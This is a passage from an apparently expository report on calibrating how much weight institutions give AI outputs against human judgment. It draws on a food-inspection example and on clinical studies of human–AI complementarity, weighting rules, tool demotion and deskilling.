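When the inspector and the tool agree, the mistakes partly offset each other. When they disagree, both mistakes lower the probability, from 31% to 10%, and the inspector releases a consignment that the agency should hold. Telling staff to trust the tool more would help when they disagree with it but make them overconfident when they agree.

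Language models can also have too little influence. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial used an old model and written cases, but it shows how little an accurate tool may improve the final decision.

In everyday practice, it can be hard to tell whether reliance is improving. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed the clinical use of an AI system that detects blood clots in the lungs. Disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first, then levelled off. Radiologists could have learned when the AI was right, or they could have stopped questioning it. Deciding between these explanations would require the radiologists' first judgments and the correct diagnoses.

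### When a person with AI beats both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use the same three records to work out when a person assisted by AI is more accurate than the person or the AI alone. The first judgment, the AI output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight reliance patterns. The agency's table covers the four in which the person and the AI first disagree. In the other four, they start with the same answer, right or wrong, and the person either keeps or changes it.

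If people never change an answer that the AI shares, the team beats both its members when two conditions hold:

1. Overrides are right more often than wrong. An override means that the final decision follows the person against the AI.
2. Switches to the AI's answer are helpful more often than harmful.

The first condition makes the team better than the AI, and the second makes it better than the person. In the agency's example, the inspectors alone are right on 910 of 1,000 consignments and the tool on 895. When they work with the tool, the inspectors make 80 right overrides and 39 wrong ones, and 40 helpful switches and 14 harmful ones. The team is right on 936 consignments, which is 41 more than the tool (80 − 39) and 26 more than the inspectors alone (40 − 14).

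People sometimes abandon a shared answer. If doing so causes more harm than good, the surplus from right overrides and the surplus from helpful switches must each exceed the net harm.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians gave a first diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The last two columns below are derived from their counts of the eight patterns.

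| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Clinicians switched when they were wrong and the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
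| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 90% | 81% |

In the last three studies, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, assistance made clinicians more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its errors, but their counts suggest that clinicians fell short because they kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. In those four studies, clinicians also kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they were hardly deferring too much.

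A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to catch. In the bleeding study, the AI was right in 1,025 disagreements and the clinicians in 485. Even if the clinicians had kept all 485 correct answers, they would have needed to accept the AI's answer in more than half of the other 1,025 cases to be more accurate than the AI alone.

A larger body of evidence shows the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses differences in units of standard deviation to compare tasks scored on different scales.

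| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which people classified about 81% of bird images correctly, an AI about 73%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

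That may be true, but the clinical counts also suggest a simpler reason. People usually keep their own answers, so the team's accuracy starts near theirs. If they are more accurate than the AI, correctly switching to its answer a few times is enough for the team to beat both. If the AI is more accurate, they have to switch often just to match it.

Comparing the combination with its better member is a strict test, since an institution may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments divided the task in advance between people and AI. The results therefore provide little evidence about roles such as triage in the Swedish mammography trial.

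### Judging first and adding friction

Asking people to commit to a judgment before they see the AI output takes little effort and produces the records that the agency needs. It doesn't stop them from changing their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, then consulted GPT-4 and revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. The experiment used a single case and randomised only which patient the physicians saw, so it can't show how much they would have improved by thinking again without GPT-4.

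Having people judge a case before they see the AI output doesn't ensure that they give it the right weight either. Clinicians judged first in all seven of the studies above, and in five of them they accepted fewer than half of the AI's useful corrections. Judging first may encourage people to defend an answer they have already written down. None of these studies compared it with showing the AI output first, so its effect on under-reliance is uncertain.

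Campagner and colleagues recommend other kinds of friction, such as having the AI withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. The agency might also make officers write a short reason before overriding the rule. But Rosbach and colleagues' results suggest that rushed people rely more on the AI, so adding steps without allowing more time could increase that reliance. The agency should use friction where it can change a decision. If each written reason takes five minutes, requiring them for all 1,000 consignments would take about 83 hours, compared with about 14 for only the 173 disagreements.

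### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

Telling staff that a tool is 89.5% accurate may not help them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes a 272-person experiment comparing five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions. They made better decisions when they were shown how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system better, so asking staff whether they find such information useful could give the wrong answer.

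Information about similar cases is useful because a tool's errors are rarely spread evenly. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue with an AI's help. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, people became worse at telling its good advice from its bad. A record of how often its dengue diagnoses were right would have revealed the problem, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

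For a shellfish consignment, the food agency could replace the overall figure with "caught 8 of 12 contaminated shellfish consignments". It should give both numbers because 12 cases are few and "67%" would look more precise than it is. The agency also has to decide which consignments count as similar before looking at the results, or it could choose whichever group makes the tool look good or bad.

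### Explanations and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining an AI's answers, which might help people notice bad reasons, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI's diagnosis of an X-ray, followed by the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

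Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, teams did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. People may need feedback to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers.

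None of the studies randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments also received immediate feedback and learned little from it, but their feedback was much noisier than a laboratory result that shows whether a consignment was contaminated, because a single recovery doesn't reveal whether a label is correct. The agency could train officers on old cases with known results, so that they see the records, the flag, the explanation and the answer within a minute instead of waiting a week.

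General training may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in how to use AI.

### Using a formula instead of judgment

The agency could avoid many of these problems by having officers enter their findings and letting a formula combine them with the flag. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and statistical ones. The statistical method did at least as well in almost all of them. A formula gives the same answer for the same inputs, unaffected by fatigue or memorable cases.

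Berger and colleagues write that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments reliably beat either alone, but the no-free-lunch theorem makes this too optimistic for an institution without joint records. Such methods also usually need more information than two yes-or-no answers, such as how confident each side is.

Meehl also raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and you then learn that the professor has broken a leg. You should ignore the formula, which has no input for broken legs. No formula can include every rare fact that might matter, so someone has to be able to override it.

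Clinicians' overrides of AI helped in some studies and hurt in others. In the four clinical studies where the team failed to beat the AI, clinicians overrode it correctly 1,019 times and incorrectly 1,339 times, which fits the usual objection that people see exceptions too often. They would have done better never to override it. In the other three studies, correct overrides outnumbered incorrect ones by 1,493 to 605, so a ban would have made those teams worse. The spinal X-ray team's gain of 9 percentage points suggests that its clinicians could often tell which source to trust in a particular case. An institution can't settle in general whether people should override AI, but it can count how often its own staff do so correctly and incorrectly.

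An institution can also allow overrides only when they are based on facts that the formula doesn't already include. An officer who releases the flagged peppers because they looked fine is counting the inspection twice, since the 31% chance of contamination already accounts for it. But if the officer discovers that the tool processed another consignment's records, the flag is no longer evidence about these peppers. Their chance of contamination is then 5%, and the officer should release them.

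The agency should test a random sample of the consignments that officers release by overriding a hold. If more than 20% of them are contaminated, the overrides do more harm than good. The agency can then narrow the list of acceptable reasons, or add to the formula any reason that repeatedly proves correct.

### The personal cost of disagreeing with an AI

Staff may ignore even a well-designed rule if following it puts them at risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on a study in which mock jurors considered malpractice claims against radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more often than when the AI had also missed the condition. Fewer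 jurors sided with the patient when they learned the AI's error rate.

The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because an AI's flag is some evidence that the problem was visible on the scan, though the evidence is weaker the more often the AI raises false alarms. But courts see only the overrides that went wrong, because radiologists are not sued for correctly dismissing false alarms and sparing patients further tests.

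This imbalance can change a person's action threshold. The agency regards a miss as four times as bad as a needless hold. An officer who expects blame for any miss that follows an override might regard such a miss as 19 times as bad, which lowers the threshold from 20% to 5%. The officer would then hold flagged consignments even after two clean inspections, when their chance of contamination is about 17% and the agency wants them released. The officer might also release unflagged consignments too readily, since the tool would share the blame. In both cases, the officer would give the tool more weight than the agency intended.

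In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors who followed a wrong output, but not those who overrode a right one, would give doctors another reason to defer to AI.

Bettelheim reports that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk, if they can find the time. The food agency's rule could likewise require a second inspection before an officer releases a flagged consignment. The agency should also judge officers by whether they followed the rule on the evidence they had, even when a consignment later proves contaminated. Each officer's file could then record the rule, both inspection results and how often flags at this port are false alarms (90 of every 175).

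## Revising the weight over time

Even if every officer follows the rule exactly, the weight it gives the tool's output can become outdated. That weight was based on one version of the tool, used at one port with one group of inspectors, and any of these can change while the written rule stays the same.

### Why a weight goes stale

A new version of the vendor's tool could be more accurate on average but less accurate on shellfish. Even a version with the same error rates could err on different consignments, which would make the agency's joint records of the tool and the inspector out of date. The agency should log the version number with every output and require the vendor to announce changes.

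The consignments may change too. If contamination becomes more common, the agency can start from the new rate and keep the same likelihood ratio. But the ratio becomes outdated when contaminated consignments start to look different in the records, for instance because a contaminant turns up in a product that has always been clean.

People also adapt to the tool. Exporters who notice that expired certificates trigger flags will renew their certificates, but they won't necessarily wash their peppers any better. If this lowered the tool's detection rate from 85% to 60%, the chance that an unflagged consignment is contaminated would rise from just under 2% to nearly 5%.

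The other sources of evidence can also become less reliable. Suppose managers shorten inspections, and inspectors now find fault with only 40% of contaminated consignments instead of 55%. A clean inspection is then weaker evidence of safety, so flagged peppers that pass one have a 37% chance of being contaminated instead of 31%, even though the tool hasn't changed.

### Carrying over part of an old record

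When the agency switches to a new version of an AI system, most of the accuracy record it has comes from the old version. For example, the old version of the system that judges suppliers' safety plans might have been right on 940 of 1,000 plans, and the new version on 85 of the first 100.

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, keeps part of the old record by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, called the discount here. For counts of right and wrong answers, this is the same as multiplying the old counts by the discount before adding the new ones, as *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* explains. With a discount of a tenth, the old record becomes 94 right out of 100. Adding the new version's 85 out of 100 gives 179 out of 200.

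| Share of the old record kept | Old cases counted | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85% |
| A tenth | 100 | 89.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 93% |

The choice can change decisions. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, then when they agree they should overrule an AI that is right 85% or 89.5% of the time, but not one that is right 93% of the time.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best discount for predicting new data. For a single accuracy figure, the number of old cases to count is

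1 / (1/*N*₀ + 2*D*),

where *N*₀ is the size of the old record and *D* measures how far apart the versions are. If the old version's true accuracy is *p*₀ and the new one's is *p*, then

*D* = *p*₀ ln(*p*₀/*p*) + (1 − *p*₀) ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*)).

If the new version's true accuracy is 92%, the agency should count the 1,000 old cases as about 145. At 90% it should count them as about 47, and at 85% as about 12. A longer old record would hardly help at 85%, because the count can never exceed 1/(2*D*), or about 13. Counting a large record from a very different model in full is worse than having no old record.

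The agency can't determine the best discount because it doesn't know the new version's true accuracy. But the discount doesn't have to be exact, since Reznik calculates that doubling the best one does little harm. The agency also doesn't have to keep lowering the discount, because new cases dilute the old ones. If the new version were right on 850 of 1,000 plans, counting a tenth of the old record would raise the estimate only from 85% to 85.8%.

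### Who chooses the discount

A vendor whose old version performed well will want the new version to get full credit for that record, and so may the manager who bought the system. Drug regulation has a similar conflict of interest, because a company can strengthen a new trial by borrowing data from earlier ones. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of a draft guidance, covers such borrowing. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that the company has to justify the borrowing, subject to the regulator's review, with explicit criteria for success and an advance evaluation of how the design would perform, often by simulation. At the food agency, the staff who measure reliability should set the discount on the old record before they see the new version's results.

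An agency can base the discount for the old record on how often the two versions disagree. If both judge the same 1,000 recent plans and differ on 20, their accuracy on those plans can't differ by more than 2 percentage points, whatever the correct answers are. By Reznik's formula, a gap of 2 points in either direction justifies counting the old record as roughly 100 to 145 cases, so counting each old case as a tenth of a case would be sensible. If the versions differ on 200 plans, the old record is weak evidence of the new version's accuracy. If the agency has kept the 1,000 old plans and the new version hasn't learned the answers, the better option is to run the new version on all of them, which removes the need for a discount.

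Another option is to let the new results affect the discount, as several methods in *From priors to performance* (2026) do. That would help here, because a system that was still right 94% of the time would have only about one chance in a thousand of scoring 85 or worse out of 100. The new version is therefore almost certainly less accurate on these plans, and even a tenth is too much weight for the old data. However, Reznik cites a proof that a common method of this kind always discounts the old data to some extent, even when old and new match perfectly.

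Carry-over also makes it easier for a bad version to pass. Suppose the agency accepts a new version only if its estimated accuracy is at least 90%. Without the old record, the version must get 90 of 100 plans right. With a tenth of the old record included, it needs only 86. A version that is really right 85% of the time would pass about 10% of the time without the old record and 46% of the time with a tenth of it. The agency could raise the required accuracy until such a version again passed only 10% of the time, but then the old record would no longer help good versions either. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* concludes that this loss of benefit is typical when an institution strictly limits false approvals.

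### Updating the weight after every case

An institution can adjust its weights whenever an outcome arrives, instead of waiting for a new version or an annual review. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *AdaWeather* for temperature forecasts over India, because no AI or conventional model is consistently best. They point out that a combination that is learned from past data and then fixed offers no guarantee once conditions shift.

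The simplest method is the multiplicative weights rule, also called Hedge:

1. Give each of the *N* sources the same weight.
2. Use the current weights to make the decision.
3. When the outcome arrives, score each source's loss from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong).
4. Multiply each source's weight by *e*^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate that sets how strongly the agency reacts to an error.
5. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

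de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, set out the guarantee. The agency's loss on each case is the weighted average of the sources' losses, which is its chance of an error if it picks a source to follow at random according to the weights. Over *T* cases, its total loss exceeds the best source's by at most

(ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

Raising η shrinks the first term, because the agency reduces a bad source's weight sooner, but increases the second, because the agency also reacts more to bad luck. Setting η to √(8 ln *N*/*T*) makes the two terms equal and gives a total of √((*T* ln *N*)/2).

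With two sources and 1,000 cases, η is about 0.074 and each error multiplies a source's weight by about 0.93. If the AI is wrong on the first case and the staff are right, the AI's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.48. Its weight is 0.32 when it has made 10 more errors than the staff, and about 0.10 when it has made 30 more. The agency's expected loss is guaranteed to exceed the better source's by no more than √(1,000 × 0.693/2), or about 19 units. If the better source makes 100 errors, the agency should expect at most 119, even though it didn't know in advance which source was better.

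This limit holds for any sequence of cases, including one an opponent designed to defeat the rule. Always following the source with the better record has no such guarantee. de Rooij and colleagues describe two sources that take turns being wrong, so whichever is ahead is about to err. Each is wrong about half the time, but someone who always follows the leader is wrong nearly every time. In stable conditions, though, following the leader works very well and can beat more cautious rules.

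Calculating η requires knowing the number of cases in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that an agency that doesn't know this number can instead lower η as cases accumulate, which raises the limit from about 19 to 26.

A more serious drawback is that the rule is judged against the best single source, while a mixture of the two may be better than either. Over time, the rule will move nearly all the weight to whichever source errs less. The agency can avoid this by treating several mixtures as separate sources, such as those that give the AI a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With these five sources, the limit rises to about 28 units, but it is now measured relative to the best of the five mixtures. Dhanuka and colleagues extend the idea to every possible mixture.

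### Late outcomes and changes in the best source

The rule can adjust for an error only after the outcome is known. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes how to handle a fixed delay of τ cases by running τ + 1 separate copies of the rule in rotation. By a copy's next turn, the outcome of its last case has arrived. But each copy learns from only a small share of the cases, and the limit on the extra loss grows by a factor of √(τ + 1).

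If 100 consignments arrive during the week a laboratory test takes, that factor is about 10 and the limit for 1,000 cases rises from 19 units to 187. A limit that high is almost useless when the better source makes only about 100 errors. Delay does less harm if the cases come at random from stable conditions, because it then adds a roughly fixed amount of loss instead of multiplying it. The rule suits the hurricane centre much better, because the centre learns within days where each storm went. The food agency also has to score both sources on the same consignments, so it could update the weights only from the cases it tests, including its random audit.

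The basic rule responds slowly when the best source changes. Suppose the AI has made 200 fewer errors than the staff when an update makes it unreliable. After that, the AI would have to make 200 more errors than the staff before their weights were equal again.

A variant called Fixed-Share prevents this by moving a small share α of the total weight back to an equal split after each case:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/*N*.

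With two sources and α at 1%, neither source's weight can fall below 0.5%, so the ruined AI would lose its lead after at most 72 extra errors. The drawback is that the agency always gives some weight to the worse source.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) improves on Fixed-Share for cases where the best source tends to be one that was best before. Its method keeps some of the weight each source earned in the past. This would suit a tool that is better than the inspectors every summer and worse every winter.

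They also give much stronger guarantees for probabilities scored by squared error. With two sources and a suitable formula for combining them, the extra loss is at most about 0.35 units however many cases there are, or 4.6 units over 1,000 cases if the best source changes once. An agency that plans to revise its weights continuously therefore has good reason to ask for probabilities instead of flags.

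### Raising and lowering the AI's role

Most institutions will occasionally change the role an AI output plays, rather than adjust its weight after every case. They should write down the conditions for a change in advance, because after a run of good results almost any record can look good enough. The agency might use the following rules.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool meets its target in two planned reviews in a row | Move up one role |
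| A control chart falls below its lower limit | Move down one role while staff investigate |
| The vendor releases a new version | Return to an advisory role until staff have tested it |
| The tool makes one severe error | Suspend its role for similar consignments |

The target should relate to the decision the new role controls. Before letting a flag block a consignment that has passed inspection, the agency could require the whole interval for the chance of contamination to lie above its 20% action threshold. It should also limit the number of reviews, because a tool with a 5% chance of meeting the target by luck at each review has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in twelve monthly reviews.

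A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that chance alone would rarely cross, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. If the agency tests 100 flagged consignments a month, it should find about 49 contaminated, and the limits are about 34 and 64. A small decline can stay within the monthly limits. If the laboratory found 42 every month, each result would be within them, but the six-month total of 252 would be below its own lower limit of about 255. The agency should therefore chart running totals as well as monthly results.

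The share of consignments flagged can be charted sooner because it needs no laboratory result. Out of 1,000 arrivals a month, the tool should flag between about 139 and 211. However, if the tool broke and flagged the usual 17.5% at random, only the laboratory chart would show it, at about 10 contaminated in every 100. A result above the upper limit needs a different response, because contamination may have risen while the tool still works.

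One severe error is harder to handle. Suppose the tool passes a load of shellfish that then kills someone. The tool caught 34 of 40 contaminated consignments in the agency's trial, so adding this miss lowers its detection rate only from 85% to 83%. But the cause might be a fault that affects many other consignments, such as a record format the tool can't read. The agency should stop using the tool for similar consignments while it finds the cause and checks what else the tool has passed. It should also set a date for deciding whether to resume, because inspectors working alone miss 45 of every 100 contaminated consignments.

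### Should demotion be faster than promotion?

The agency shouldn't wait for proof that a tool has failed, because a broken tool adds more loss than a working one saves. If a miss counts as 4 units, the expected loss from following the flags of a working tool is 150 units per 1,000 consignments, and the loss from following the inspector is 225. If the tool has broken and flags 17.5% of consignments at random, the loss from following it is about 488. Compared with following the inspector, following the flags saves 75 units if the tool works and adds about 263 if it has broken. The agency should stop following the flags as soon as the chance that the tool has broken exceeds 75/(75 + 263), or about 22%.

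But the agency should start following the flags again once the chance of a fault falls below the same 22% threshold. The stakes alone justify requiring strong evidence that the tool works, but not keeping the tool demoted after that evidence has been obtained.

A better argument for slow promotion is that a bad update can ruin every output overnight, whereas it takes many cases to establish that a tool works. Vendors and managers also have reasons to push for promotion, while few people have a reason to push for demotion. Each change of role means retraining staff, so promoting and demoting a tool every month would be expensive even if each change were correct.

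Fast demotion and slow promotion can keep a good tool out of use. If false alarms come once every 20 months and the tool needs six months to regain its role, it will spend nearly a quarter of its time demoted. Demotion also isn't always the cautious choice. If a hospital withdraws software that helps radiologists find cancers, they will probably miss more cancers, although nobody will blame the withdrawal for any particular one. On balance, the agency should demote a tool quickly, but it should immediately schedule the review that could restore the tool's role, and it should count the losses from withholding a good tool as well as those from relying on a bad one.

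### Evidence on loss of skill

Demotion works only if staff can still do the job without the tool. The main evidence that they might be unable to comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used. The study compares only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

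Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

The study was not randomised, and the centres became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the decline, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also warned against blaming AI alone. Sánchez's review of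 the literature found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a trial that found no loss. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

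| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, though, the interval includes a true fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference, which is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Working with AI might make people less attentive without destroying their skill, and the effect might fade once they stop using it.

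Training with AI may help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results working independently than those who had trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

In a letter replying to the Polish study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill rather than losing it. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs if the software fails or misleads. In a response printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their study as generating hypotheses rather than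 settling the question. Permanent loss of skill remains unproven, but the evidence is strong enough for an institution to start measuring its doctors' skills.

### Why weaker staff make the AI look better

A hospital may give AI too much weight if it measures the benefit using only results from after AI was introduced. In the Polish study, doctors in that later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI seemed to add 2.9 percentage points. But the rate before AI was introduced was 28.4%, which is 3.1 points higher than the later rate with AI. Either difference could be due to chance, but patients may have gained nothing from AI's introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits in the same way, if doctors in the comparison groups had already grown used to AI.

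The weighting formulas have the same weakness because they depend on how the sources compare. Suppose the AI's estimates of how long peppers will keep have an error spread of 1.0 day, and the staff's spread worsens from 1.5 days to 2.0 through lack of practice. If the errors are uncorrelated, the AI's best weight rises from 0.69 to 0.80, while the error spread of the combined estimate grows from 0.83 days to 0.89. The new weight is correct for today's staff. But if the agency takes it as a sign that the AI has improved and gives staff even less to do, their estimates may get worse, which would raise the AI's weight again at the next calculation.

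The agency should therefore track the unaided accuracy of the tool and the staff separately, and compare each with its level before deployment. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend separate audits of work with and without AI, along with regular practice with the AI switched off. The agency can get both the practice and the measurement by hiding the flag on a random 5% of consignments and letting inspectors decide those alone. With the loss values used above, this adds about 4 units of loss per 1,000 consignments, the same as one extra miss.
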